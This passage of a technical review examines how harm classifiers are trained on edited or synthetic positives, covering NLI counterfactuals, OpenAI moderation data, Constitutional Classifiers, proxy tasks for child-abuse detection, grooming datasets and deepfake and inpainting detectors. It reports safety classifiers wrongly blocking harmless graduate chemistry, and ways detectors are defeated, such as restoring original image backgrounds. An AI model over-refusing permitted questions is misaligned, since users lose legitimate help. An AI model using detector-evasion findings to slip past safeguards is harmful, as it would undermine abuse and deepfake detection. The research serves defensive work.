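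Staying close to the original may also matter less than the theory suggests. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment while keeping only the main nouns and phrases. Classifiers trained on these looser rewrites beat those trained on minimal automatic edits on nearly every test, and beat those trained on crowdworkers' careful edits on most tests from other domains. The rewrites were more varied and natural. Fairly high similarity to the original still helped, so the best edits fell between a one-word change and a new text.

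### How edits can narrow what a model learns

In Joshi and He's mathematical model, the edits work only if they change every genuine feature. If a harm has two signs and the editors change only one, the other appears in both members of each pair. The classifier then gives it no weight, as with an unreliable feature. Joshi and He prove that when the edited features carry too little of the genuine signal, training on the pairs is worse than not editing.

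In one study, researchers sorted human edits of SNLI examples into types, such as inserting words, swapping a single word or changing a number. Each training set had 1,400 examples, either all unedited or half originals and half edits of one type. A model trained on insertions scored 79% on other insertions, compared with 75% for a model trained on unedited data. On edits that added or removed a negation, it scored only 55%, compared with 69% for the unedited baseline. Models trained on the same number of examples but more types of edit generalised better to a broader dataset.

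On that broader dataset, edited pairs beat an equal number of unedited examples only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the editors kept making the same kinds of change, while new unedited examples still added new features. Better language models also gained less from the edits, which made almost no difference to BERT and lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which was trained on more text, from 74% to 70%.

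Editing also strengthened a shortcut that SNLI already had. Sentences containing "not" or "no" were mostly contradictions, and the edits made the imbalance worse. On a test designed to break this link, accuracy was 50% after training on edited data and 58% after training on unedited data. The overused negation is an editing trace left by people's habits rather than by software. It is especially hard to remove because it is in the words the edit was supposed to change.

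Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, similarly found that adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust to difficult cases. They still considered such edits useful for testing.

When a harm is rare, these comparisons weaken the case for edited pairs less than they seem to. Both studies compare an hour spent editing with an hour spent collecting ordinary examples, but a developer who cannot collect positives doesn't have that choice. Such a developer is also likely to have few examples, and edits helped most when examples were few. The narrowing is a more serious problem, because an editor who has seen only descriptions of a harm will probably know only some of its forms, and the classifier may learn to ignore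 the forms the editor left out.

Two recent methods target these weaknesses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to a label. A language model then writes new pairs containing the same phrase with a different label, until the phrase no longer predicts either label. This is close to a direct application of Gardner and colleagues' criterion, although it can only fix phrases that the search has found. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which concerns models that score AI answers during training, changing a genuine quality of an answer can also change irrelevant ones. Its method adds pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. Neither paper repeats Joshi and He's experiments, so they don't show whether current models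 would narrow as much as RoBERTa did.

### Contrasting examples in OpenAI's moderation system

Developers of commercial classifiers have used the same reasoning on a larger scale. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that early versions of a moderation model at OpenAI confidently labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful. To correct this, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. Both classes came from the same templates, so the model could not predict the label from the template alone. The team attributes the improvement to the model having to learn the combination of insult and group, because neither was enough on its own.

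The team measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. The test examples came from real user traffic, so the scores measure more than success on synthetic examples. The team started with about 90,000 labelled examples from public sources, then added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and then 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With real traffic as well |
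|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Contrasting examples clearly helped with hate, where the team had identified a specific mistake and written templates to correct it. They helped little with self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell by almost half. Real examples raised scores in every category by far more, but the team added them last, so the two gains can't be compared cleanly.

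Markov and colleagues also generated synthetic examples amounting to twice their labelled dataset, and labelled each by what they had asked the generator to produce. Adding these examples made the model worse. They suspect that errors in the synthetic data confused a model that already had plenty of good data, and note that studies reporting benefits had mostly started with very little. A developer of a detector for a rare harm also starts with very little data, but would lack the results in the table's last column and so could not have discovered that the synthetic examples had made the model worse on one category.

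### Constitutional Classifiers and difficult chemistry

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers apply the idea of contrast to whole topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them to detect requests for help with chemical weapons and answers that provide it. As with HaloGuard, a language model generated both harmful and harmless examples from a constitution, here a list of harmful and harmless categories. Other models translated and paraphrased these examples for variety, and the team added a fixed pool of harmless conversations from contractors. The harmful and harmless examples are more alike in HaloGuard, which uses matched pairs.

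The harmless categories included ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of household chemicals, unrelated subjects, and harms other than chemical weapons. Generating examples for them improved detection by more than 40% over using the contractors' pool alone, and leaving out any one of these groups made the classifiers worse. The team discarded one batch of supposedly benign examples because they resembled the harmful categories so closely that they made the labels less reliable.

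In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Their false-positive rate on chemistry questions was 1.50% in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26.05% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written to be hard to answer even with a search engine.

The MMLU result rules out the simplest topic shortcut, flagging chemistry in general, because those questions are also about chemistry. The classifiers could still have learned a narrower shortcut based on technical depth. Several of the harmless categories describe introductory material, such as high-school chemistry, while a useful answer about making a weapon would be detailed and advanced. If few of the harmless training examples were equally advanced, technical depth would have predicted the label.

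Sharma and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the classifiers lacked the expertise to tell dangerous chemistry from merely difficult chemistry. They found that, at the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both sets of questions. They conclude that the errors come from the classifiers' limited ability and not from a flaw in the method.

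The trend is evidence against the worst case, in which technical depth separates the training classes as cleanly as the trace did in the worked example. In that case, nothing in the training data would have made a larger classifier rely on depth less. But a milder shortcut would produce the same trend, because a larger network can extract subtle features more easily and so depends less on the obvious one. The comparison also fixed robustness at only 20%, so it gives little information about how many harmless questions a larger classifier would flag at a stricter setting.

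A better test would keep the size of the classifier fixed and add harmless graduate-level chemistry to its training data. A steep drop in false positives would suggest that the classifier had learned a shortcut from the original data, while little change would suggest that it lacked ability. Sharma and colleagues report a roughly similar preliminary result. False positives fell after they looked for harmless subjects that a classifier flagged too often, added those subjects to the constitution and retrained the classifier. This suggests that gaps in the harmless examples caused at least some of the errors.

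The successor system uses the same kind of synthetic data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged 0.05% of queries during a month on real traffic. The system's first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, and it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The paper suggests generating data aimed at the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

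A low false-positive rate across all traffic can hide a high rate in a small group of queries. If graduate-level chemistry made up 0.1% of queries and the system wrongly flagged 26% of those queries, this would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. A classifier with an overall rate of 0.05% could therefore still block about a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions.

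## The case for proxy tasks in place of synthetic positives

Researchers who build detectors for child sexual abuse material often train models on proxy tasks, such as age estimation, instead of creating synthetic positives. Authorised staff then run the finished model on real material.

Proxy tasks avoid two problems with edited positives. Nobody has altered the training examples, so there is no editing trace to learn, and annotators label each photograph by what it shows. The ideal proxy classifier computes p(*x* | proxy positive) / p(*x* | proxy negative). Both terms come from genuine data, but neither describes the harm. Switching to proxies therefore replaces the editing trace with a distribution mismatch, which is an improvement only if the mismatch does less damage.

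### Who may train on real material

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes who may train models on abuse material, mainly under US law. Police and reporting hotlines may do so, and hotlines can also give another organisation narrow, secure access to the material. AI developers generally may not train on it, although some may be allowed to convert material found on their own platforms into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an image) and train on those. The police have the clearest authority but may lack the money or expertise to build a detector.

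England and Wales have a new legal defence for approved organisations that test whether an AI system can produce abuse material. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence is not yet in operation and that the United States has no equivalent. The defence it describes covers testing, so it would not help a developer who wants to train a detector.

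Another reason to keep real material out of training, according to Coelho and colleagues, is that a model can leak it. Attackers can sometimes recover training examples from a trained model, and even training methods designed to protect privacy can reveal general statistics about the data. Coelho and colleagues also report that the UK government forbids all training on its Child Abuse Image Database.

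A leak could also have legal consequences. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, and the US Department of Justice both treat data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image. Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether this could apply to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The evidence they cite suggests that training images can rarely be recovered from a model. Researchers tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated training images from some image generators and found only 109 near copies. Recovering an image from a detector is probably harder, because it outputs a score instead of a picture.

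### The five-step protocol

Coelho and colleagues define a proxy task as a sub-task of recognising abuse imagery, combined with the restrictions that apply to the real material. One such sub-task is recognising rooms. The restrictions include having very few labelled examples, poor lighting and the limited hardware of many police forces. A model that succeeds only with a million labelled photographs and a large computer may be useless to the people who need it.

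Their protocol has five steps:

1. Researchers ask police partners what the real material is like and which features help to identify it.
2. They define the proxy task, including its public datasets and scoring rules.
3. They test the best existing methods on it.
4. They design a better method, still using only lawful data.
5. Police staff run the final model on real material, and the results inform the next round of the first step.

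The protocol starts with police input because outsiders are likely to choose the wrong task, most obviously nudity detection. In interview studies that Coelho and colleagues cite, specialists explained that nudity alone does not make an image indecent. They also found clues in the surroundings and in the other files stored with an image. A developer who edits harmless data into synthetic positives also has to guess what the harm looks like. Under this protocol, police can correct a wrong guess before training starts.

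### A trial with indoor scenes

Following this advice, Coelho and colleagues classified indoor scenes from only a few examples. They fine-tuned their models on public photographs of 268 kinds of scene, with 600 of each, and tested them on eight other kinds that earlier researchers had selected as relevant to police work.

The training consisted of many small simulated tasks. In each one, the network saw a few labelled photographs per class and had to classify new ones by comparison. It learned a function *f* that turns a photograph into a vector, so that photographs of the same kind of scene end up close together. To classify a new image *x*, the system averages the vectors of five labelled reference images for each class *c* into a single vector *m_c*, and chooses the class with the largest

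cos(*f*(*x*), *m_c*),

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Moving to a new subject only requires new reference images. The weights stay the same, so no real material enters them.

The best of the eleven methods the researchers compared scored 53% on the public photographs after pre-training on a small general image collection, and 72% after pre-training on a much larger one. A Brazilian Federal Police agent then labelled 374 images from an internal police collection by type of room and found six of the eight types. The researchers sent their code to the police and never handled the images.

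| Test | Source of reference images | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene type, public photographs | Public | 69.3% | 12.5% |
| Scene type, police images | Public | 43.4% | At most 17% |
| Scene type, police images | Police | 63.4% | 17% |
| Six categories of police image, including abuse, suspected abuse and adult pornography | Police | 50.8% | 17% |
| Abuse or not, a separate police benchmark | Police | 65.4% | 50% |

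The first two rows show the effect of the distribution mismatch. With public reference images, the model's score fell by about 26 points when it was tested on police images. It still beat an earlier model that had trained on the full public dataset for the same eight scene types and scored 36.7% on police images. Using police reference images recovered most of the loss, although the scoring differed slightly between the rows.

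The last three rows therefore depend on real examples. The method avoids training the model on abuse material, but wherever the police use it to recognise abuse directly, someone authorised has to store a few labelled images for comparison. This takes far fewer images than a training set, but a developer with no access to real positives could not supply them.

The results on abuse itself are modest. In the six-category test, the model often confused abuse with suspected abuse and adult pornography. On the separate benchmark, it did well on abuse images but poorly on the others, which the researchers attributed to lawful images containing nudity. An investigator sorting a seized hard drive might accept many false alarms to see the most likely files first. But on a large platform, where nearly every upload is harmless, the same error rate would produce more false alarms than moderators could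 review. Coelho and colleagues propose scene recognition as one of several components in a detector.

The police noticed that many of the bedrooms in the public photographs looked like pictures in a magazine. A model could learn to recognise tidy, well-lit rooms and then fail on ordinary ones, so the styling could act as a shortcut even though nobody had edited the photographs.

### Adult content and age

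Most earlier detectors used two other proxies, adult-content detection and age estimation, often together. The idea is that a sexually explicit image that shows a child is abuse, and developers can get lawful data for each task separately.

*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) comes closest to testing the first proxy directly. The researchers worked with a Polish reporting hotline whose staff had labelled 7,688 images, most of them illegal. They could not look at the illegal images, but ran their programs on an isolated server and received summary results. Their classifier decided only whether an image was sexually explicit, and a separate model assessed age.

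The classifier was 89.6% accurate on held-out hotline images when it was trained on other images from the hotline, and 71.0% accurate when it was trained only on adult pornography and ordinary photographs. About 64% of the hotline images were explicit, so flagging every image would have been about 64% accurate, only about 7 points below the classifier trained on the proxy images.

The ranking was reversed on the adult-pornography test set, where the proxy classifier scored 79.4% and the hotline classifier 74.5%. A developer without access to the hotline would have seen only these scores and chosen the proxy classifier, which was much worse on the real material.

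Gutfeter and colleagues suggest that the two sources define sexual content differently, and that adult images taken from videos often make sense only as part of a sequence. The 19-point gap may somewhat overstate the proxy's weakness, because the hotline classifier was tested on images from the same source as its training data, where any shortcut it had learned would still work. It had learned some shortcuts, and wrongly flagged some ordinary photographs that showed people eating or a bed in the room. Adding lawful, neutral photographs to an earlier stage of training removed these errors. Training on real positives doesn't prevent shortcuts if the negatives are too narrow.

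The study did not include a classifier trained on edited positives, so it shows only that this proxy did much worse than real data. Synthetic positives might have done better or worse.

It is less clear whether training on adult content first helps a classifier that is then trained on real material. Coelho and colleagues cite work from 2016 and 2018 in which it did. In Gutfeter and colleagues' experiments, a first stage of adult pornography and ordinary photographs lowered accuracy to 87.5%, while one that also included more hotline images raised it to 90.2%.

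Other evaluations of this proxy provide little evidence about abuse material. Despite its title, *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) tested a widely used Yahoo classifier only on adult images, and even on those it was 74% accurate. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a newer test in which a nudity detector missed 21% of the relevant elements in one set of real images and 25% in another. It would have missed a smaller share of whole images, since an image counts as detected when the software finds any one element.

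Training an age estimator for this purpose requires photographs of children, and Coelho and colleagues note UNICEF's advice against collecting these online without proper consent. Detecting children accurately is also still an open problem. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, had to adapt existing methods and develop new ones to find a good child detector. They were testing ways to filter the training data of image generators, and they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute because they could not run experiments on abuse material. Mai and colleagues consider it an open question when results from such substitutes carry over to real material.

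Combining proxies compounds their errors. If an age estimator and an adult-content detector each caught 90% of real cases, and their mistakes were independent, a system that required both would catch 81%. More accurate components would fix this, but would not help if they measure the wrong thing. In the hotline's data, the kind of nudity that one detector looked for was present in over 9% of the non-explicit images and absent from about 12% of one explicit category, so even a perfect detector for it would have misjudged those images.

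### Grooming and the adult decoys

The main objection to proxies is that they can have shortcuts of their own and miss what defines the harm. Research on online grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to exploit them, is a useful test of this objection because the field has long relied on substitute data. Many of its datasets take their positives from the chat logs of Perverted Justice, an organisation whose adult volunteers posed as children in chat rooms. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research, cites 16 works that used these logs.

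The decoy chats are unedited and the suspects' messages are genuine, but researchers also needed negatives, which they took from elsewhere. For a 2012 competition called PAN, organisers combined the decoy chats with various other conversations, including sexual chats between consenting adults. Including the sexual chats was a sensible precaution, since it stopped a classifier from succeeding just by spotting sexual language. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) had already warned that it would be hard to tell such chats from grooming by counting words.

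According to *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020), the organisers also left in cues that revealed which platform a conversation came from, so the competition's scores may have been too high. If one website supplies all the positives, its username format or local slang can separate the classes as cleanly as an editing trace. One system in this line of research reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 87.3%, but that score can't show how much of the success came from recognising the platform.

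Even with the platform cues removed, the suspects in the logs would still be talking to decoys. A child would probably have answered differently from an adult volunteer, and the suspects may have changed their language in response. The logs also contain very few offenders who spend little time on persuasion and quickly move on to someone else. A classifier trained on them could therefore learn the style of a decoy conversation and still miss a common pattern of abuse.

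The objection is right about these datasets but weaker against proxy tasks in general. Both classes in Coelho and colleagues' room classifier come from the same kind of source, and nobody treats "bedroom" as a label for abuse. In the decoy datasets, the substitute is labeled as the harm itself, and each class comes from a different source. Developers with access to a platform can avoid the mistake of using different sources by collecting both positives and negatives from it.

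### Training on real positives under restricted access

Some organisations have this access and train on real positives. Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025) describes image and video classifiers trained on confirmed abuse material from partners, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the main US hotline. Thorn argues that a combination of age data and adult pornography "differs drastically" from real abuse material. Thorn sells the classifier, so it has an interest in this argument. Kale and co-authors also conclude that accurate classifiers need data from offenders, but several of the co-authors work at Thorn. The hotline experiment in Poland, however, independently supports their view.

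Safe Online, which helped fund the work, reports in *AI CSAM Classifier* that the tool had screened over 1.9 billion files and flagged over 300,000 as potential abuse. That is about 0.016% of the files, so the false-positive rate was at most roughly that, even if every flag was wrong. Recall can't be estimated from these figures because nobody knows how much abuse was among the files it didn't flag. But the tool has found material that hash matching could not. Thorn reports that one flag at Flickr, a photo-sharing site, led to 2,000 abuse images that nobody had verified before.

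Safe Online also lists 19 technology companies and 400 law-enforcement agencies among the users. A model trained on real material can therefore circulate widely, despite the concerns about leakage. Coelho and colleagues still prefer models that anyone can share and check, although they admit that offenders could misuse these too.

For grooming, Roblox (2025) describes Sentinel, a system it runs on its gaming platform's chat. Sentinel converts each message into an embedding and compares it with about 13,000 harmful examples, taken from conversations that moderators had removed for endangering children, and with ordinary chat from users with a clean record. (Roblox calls the harmful examples "negative", while this report calls them "positive".) A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score. Sentinel then analyzes how each user's scores are distributed over time, because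 a few very high scores matter more than the average when someone hides harmful messages among friendly ones. Trained analysts review the users it flags.

Both collections come from the same platform, so the chat format and slang don't reveal the label, and the children in the conversations are real users. This removes the two main faults of the decoy data. The collections may still differ in a subtler way, because Roblox chose the harmless examples from users with a long history of good conduct. If offenders tend to have newer accounts, the system could partly learn to tell new accounts from old ones.

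Roblox says Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected in that period. These are real detections, many made before any user had complained. But Roblox doesn't report how many flags its analysts rejected, and the number of missed cases is unknown here too.

Restricted access can also keep unnoticed forms of abuse out of the training data. Thorn's classifier and Sentinel both learn from what reviewers confirm, and reviewers mostly see what a system or a user has already flagged. Other companies can use Sentinel's public code, but ROOST, an organisation that distributes open-source safety tools, explains that they have to fill the two collections with their own examples. A new platform that has never confirmed a case of grooming would have nothing to put in the harmful collection.

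## Whether image classifiers rely on editing traces, and when that fails

Deepfake detectors, which classify faces as manipulated or genuine, are a good test of the shortcut argument because public datasets contain many thousands of deepfakes from dozens of tools. Researchers can train a detector on positives they edited themselves and measure how well it finds deepfakes from elsewhere. A developer working on a rare harm has no such collection to test on.

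### Alpha blending and self-blended images

Many face-swapping tools generate only a face, which the software then inserts into the original picture. The usual method is alpha blending:

*I* = *M* ⊙ *F* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *B*

Here *F* is the manipulated face, *B* is the original picture, *M* is a mask with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result shows the manipulated face where the mask is 1, the original picture where it is 0, and the average of the two where it is 0.5. The face and the picture usually differ slightly in colour, sharpness or noise, so a faint border remains where they meet.

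Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, argue that leading detectors succeed mainly by finding these mismatches and make little use of implausible facial features or the patterns that image generators leave. They examined GenD, ForAda, Effort and FS-VFM, four detectors that classify single frames. These were all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset that most researchers in the field use and that includes four kinds of manipulated video.

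Ordinary deepfakes contain both a blend and a generated face, so a high score on them doesn't reveal which one a detector responds to. The team therefore used self-blended images, which Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, had introduced as training data. Software makes each one from a single genuine photograph:

1. It copies the photograph and randomly changes the colour, brightness or sharpness of one copy.
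2. It slightly resizes and shifts the copy that will supply the face.
3. It draws a mask around the face, distorts the mask's shape and blurs its edge.
4. It blends the face into the other copy with the formula above, at full strength half of the time and at 25%, 50% or 75% strength otherwise.

Shiohara and Yamasaki trained a network only on genuine videos and self-blended images. A self-blended image shows the same person and background as its original, and no part of it comes from a generator. The network's AUROC was 93.2% on a set of celebrity deepfakes and 72.4% on a harder set with many compressed and noisy videos. Training on edited positives taught the network to detect deepfakes it had never trained on, at least in the easier set.

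### What the detectors respond to

Yermakov and colleagues took nine deepfake datasets and replaced the fakes with self-blended images made from the genuine videos. A detector that recognised only generated content would have scored about 50%. GenD had a mean AUROC of 97.6%, ForAda 97.4% and FS-VFM 90.6%, although none had trained on self-blended images. Effort scored 95.9% on a version made with Poisson blending, which evens out colour differences at the border.

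Self-blended images also contain shifted features and changes in sharpness, so these scores don't isolate the border. The kind of blending made little difference to GenD, which scored 97.7% with Poisson blending and 95.1% with Laplacian blending. The detectors therefore seem to pick up compositing in general, not just alpha blending.

Another experiment removed most of the other differences between the two classes. The researchers took 178 genuine videos, brightened only the face and pasted it back. In the genuine class, they brightened whole frames by the same amount so that a bright face alone wouldn't reveal the label. With a sharp edge around the pasted face and a 10% brightness change, GenD's AUROC was above 96%, while Effort and ForAda scored about 80% and 78%. With a 20% change, Effort and ForAda both reached about 98%.

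The researchers then blurred the edge of the mask. GenD now needed a brightness change of about 60% to match its performance at 10% with a sharp edge, so most of its response had come from the edge. FS-VFM again differed, with its AUROC levelling off near 75% for both kinds of edge, even when the face was twice as bright. The researchers did not compress the edited frames. Compression would have softened the edges, so the effect may be weaker in videos shared online.

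These two experiments show that the detectors respond to blending, but they could still rely on something else to find deepfakes. To measure how much detection depends on blending, Yermakov and colleagues added 720 self-blended images, labelled either "fake" or "real", to a training set of 720 genuine and 2,880 fake examples from FaceForensics++. The table gives the mean AUROC on 15 test sets.

| Training data | Mean AUROC |
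|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ only | 89.3% |
| With self-blended images labelled "fake" | 91.1% |
| With self-blended images labelled "real" | 82.8% |

Labelling the added alpha-blended images "real" penalised the network for treating a blend as a sign of manipulation, and its AUROC fell by 6.5 points. On one test set, DeepSpeak v2.0, it fell from 72.1% to 58.8%. Networks built on two other pre-trained models also got worse. When the added images were made with Poisson or Laplacian blending instead, the mean AUROC fell only to 88.2% or 87.3%, so the alpha blend seems to matter most for detecting actual deepfakes.

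The 6.5 points are a rough measure of how much the network relied on the blend. The figure could be too low. If every fake in FaceForensics++ is a composite, all the positives still had a blend after the relabelling, but only half of the negatives did. An image without a blend was therefore certain to be genuine, so training still rewarded using the trace. The figure could also be too high, because the added images also trained the network to ignore mismatched colour and sharpness. In either case, an AUROC of 82.8% is far above chance, and some of the remaining performance probably comes from other cues.

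### When the trace helps

Yermakov and colleagues tested whether training detectors on nothing but an editing trace makes them worse. For each of five datasets, they trained one network on the genuine videos and the dataset's own fakes, and another on the same genuine videos and an equal number of self-blended images. They tested both networks on the dataset's own test set and on 14 others.

| Training dataset | Own test set, trained on its fakes | Own test set, trained on self-blended images | Other test sets, trained on its fakes | Other test sets, trained on self-blended images |
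|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 96.9% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| FFIW | 99.4% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 91.7% |
| DeepSpeak v1.1 | 99.9% | 90.8% | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 95.3% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| DeepSpeak v2.0 | 99.6% | 80.1% | 67.6% | 90.0% |

Networks trained on a dataset's own fakes always scored higher on that dataset's test set than networks trained on self-blended images. On the other test sets, training on self-blended images gave better results for four of the five datasets, and for DeepSpeak v2.0 it raised the mean score from 67.6% to 90.0%. On one of those test sets, the network trained on DeepSpeak's own fakes scored 31.6%, worse than guessing, while the one trained on self-blended images scored 98.3%.

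Replacing DeepSpeak's fakes with self-blended images helped because most of the deepfakes in the test sets are composites too. A network trained on DeepSpeak's fakes could learn features peculiar to that dataset, while a network trained on self-blended images had to learn the traces of blending, which also appear in the other datasets. The replacement didn't help with FaceForensics++ because its own fakes already contain plenty of blending.

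As in the earlier phishing example, most real cases here contain the same blending trace as the training positives, so the trace still predicts the label on these test sets. It becomes a shortcut only when the detector is applied to fakes made without blending.

Yermakov and colleagues then trained a detector, BlenD, on 25,000 real faces and self-blended versions of them. Its mean AUROC over 15 test sets was 91.3%, slightly above GenD's 90.4%. BlenD's training data contained no deepfakes, but the team chose the final version by its score on a validation set that included 4,474 deepfake videos. A developer without real examples of the harm couldn't select a version this way, but could do as Shiohara and Yamasaki had done earlier and use only self-blended images for validation.

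DeepSpeak v2.0 contains fakes from six tools, three of which paste a manipulated region back into the frame. The next table compares BlenD's AUROC on each tool's fakes with the average AUROC of six detectors, including BlenD.

| Tool | Pastes a region back | BlenD | Average of six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff2Lip | Yes | 98.0% | 89.8% |
| LatentSync | Yes | 88.4% | 78.1% |
| FaceFusion | Yes | 88.3% | 80.7% |
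| HelloMeme | No | 66.2% | 69.7% |
| MEMO | No | 62.3% | 68.4% |
| LivePortrait | No | 55.0% | 60.9% |

Each of the three tools that paste a region back was easier to detect than any of the three that don't, though six is a small number and the tools differ in other ways. The contrast is sharper in a second dataset, RedFace, where GenD had an AUROC of 99.6% on face swaps and 23.9% on wholly synthetic faces. A score that far below 50% means GenD usually rated the synthetic faces as more genuine than the real ones, possibly because a picture generated in one piece has fewer internal mismatches than an ordinary photograph.

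BlenD did better on the wholly synthetic faces, at 71.5%, so it must have learned something besides the border of a pasted face. Averaging its scores with those of FS-VFM, the detector least sensitive to blending, raised the mean AUROC over the 15 test sets to 94.0%, so the two detectors evidently make different mistakes. But the test sets consist mostly of composites, and Yermakov and colleagues note that new tools increasingly generate the whole picture. As this continues, averages over these test sets will overstate how well detectors like BlenD work.

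Developers can try to add other traces that real cases are likely to have. Sun, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Deepfakes Detection with Reconstructed-Blended Images and Multi-scale Feature Reconstruction Network*, passed genuine faces through a face-swapping generator before blending them, so the positives also carried a generator's pattern. Their AUROC was higher than Shiohara and Yamasaki's on the celebrity deepfakes (95.3% versus 93.2%) but lower on another set (83.7% versus 86.2%). They also used a new network, so neither difference is clearly due to the added pattern.

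### Inpainting and the autoencoder trace

Inpainting software fills a marked region of a picture with generated content. Most current tools use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a code and then rebuild the picture from that code. The software changes the part of the code that represents the marked region and rebuilds the whole picture, which slightly alters fine detail even outside that region.

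In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested whether detectors respond to the generated content or to the editing trace. They assembled 30,000 sets of three pictures: an original photograph, an inpainted version, and that inpainted version with the original pixels restored outside the marked region. The last two have identical generated content.

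One detector, Corvi2023, was 94.2% accurate on originals and ordinary inpainted pictures, but 55.4% accurate when the inpainted pictures had their original backgrounds. Its recall fell from 89.0% to 11.4%, but its precision stayed at 96%, so a company that reviewed only the flagged pictures would have missed the drop. Two commercial detection services also fell from over 90% accuracy to about 55%.

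The researchers then varied the content and the background separately and recorded how often Corvi2023 flagged each kind of picture.

| Picture | Generated content | Autoencoder trace in background | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with no other change | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted picture with the real content put back | No | Yes | 88% |
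| Ordinary inpainted picture | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainted picture with the original background put back | Yes | No | 11% |
| Picture from an inpainting tool that has no autoencoder | Yes | No | 10% |

The share of images flagged changes with the background but hardly with the content. Putting content back can leave a visible join, but the join can't explain this pattern, because it appears both in a picture that Corvi2023 usually flagged and in one that it usually passed. Few experiments on shortcuts separate the trace from the content this cleanly.

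B-Free, whose designers tried to remove such biases from its training data, lost less and remained 81.1% accurate. But it was only 56% accurate on edits that covered no more than a fifth of the picture, which made up about three quarters of the total. It did better on large edits, where more of the picture is generated.

Some widely used editing programs already restore the original background to make the result look better, so real cases without the trace are easy to find. Newer autoencoders also alter the background less. In tests of four tools, detection rates rose almost in proportion to how much the background changed. Four tools are too few to establish a general rule, but a detector that depends on the trace should get worse as the tools improve.

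Nebioglu and colleagues also trained their own detectors. One, built on the pre-trained model CLIP, was 98.4% accurate on ordinary inpainted pictures but 59.8% accurate on those with restored backgrounds. Its AUROC on the latter was still 82.5%, so applying the threshold discarded useful information in its scores, much as in the worked example with the harm cue and the trace. Corvi2023's AUROC on the same kind of picture was 51.9%, so a new threshold would barely improve its accuracy.

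Training the CLIP detector on pictures with restored backgrounds raised its accuracy on them to 75.3%. But the generated region had also gone through the autoencoder, so the detector could still have been finding the autoencoder's trace, in a smaller area, rather than recognising generated content.

### Tools that fail in the opposite case

Some forensic tools mark which part of a picture someone edited. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such tools on about 272,000 inpainted pictures, made from 3,124 photographs with six generative models. For several models, the collection includes both the fully rebuilt picture and a version with only the edited region pasted into the original.

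The detector CAT-Net had an average F-score of 0.89 on pictures where the edit was pasted into the original background and 0.02 on pictures where the software rebuilt every pixel. TruFor, another detector, scored 0.75 and 0.14. Both rely on a contrast between altered and unaltered pixels, and a fully rebuilt picture has no unaltered pixels. Restoring the original background creates this contrast but defeats a third detector, Corvi2023. The last step of the editing software can therefore determine which detector works, even if the picture shows the same thing.

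Training on rebuilt pictures from all the available models raised the score of a third tool, MMFusion, from 0.13 to 0.74. When Mareen and colleagues trained the tools on pictures from only one model, the tools did well on that model's pictures but badly on pictures from the others.

The collection also revealed a shortcut based on where people make edits. In most datasets of this kind, the edits replace an object, such as a cat or a pair of skis, so an object's outline is a clue to the edited area. Mareen and colleagues also included edits to random rectangles, which lack this clue. On pasted edits from one recent model, TruFor's score fell from 0.73 for objects to 0.58 for rectangles, and MMFusion's fell from 0.59 to 0.45. CAT-Net's rose from 0.87 to 0.92, so it seems not to have used the clue. Developers who turn harmless pictures into positive examples by editing them could create the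 same problem if they always edit a similar place.

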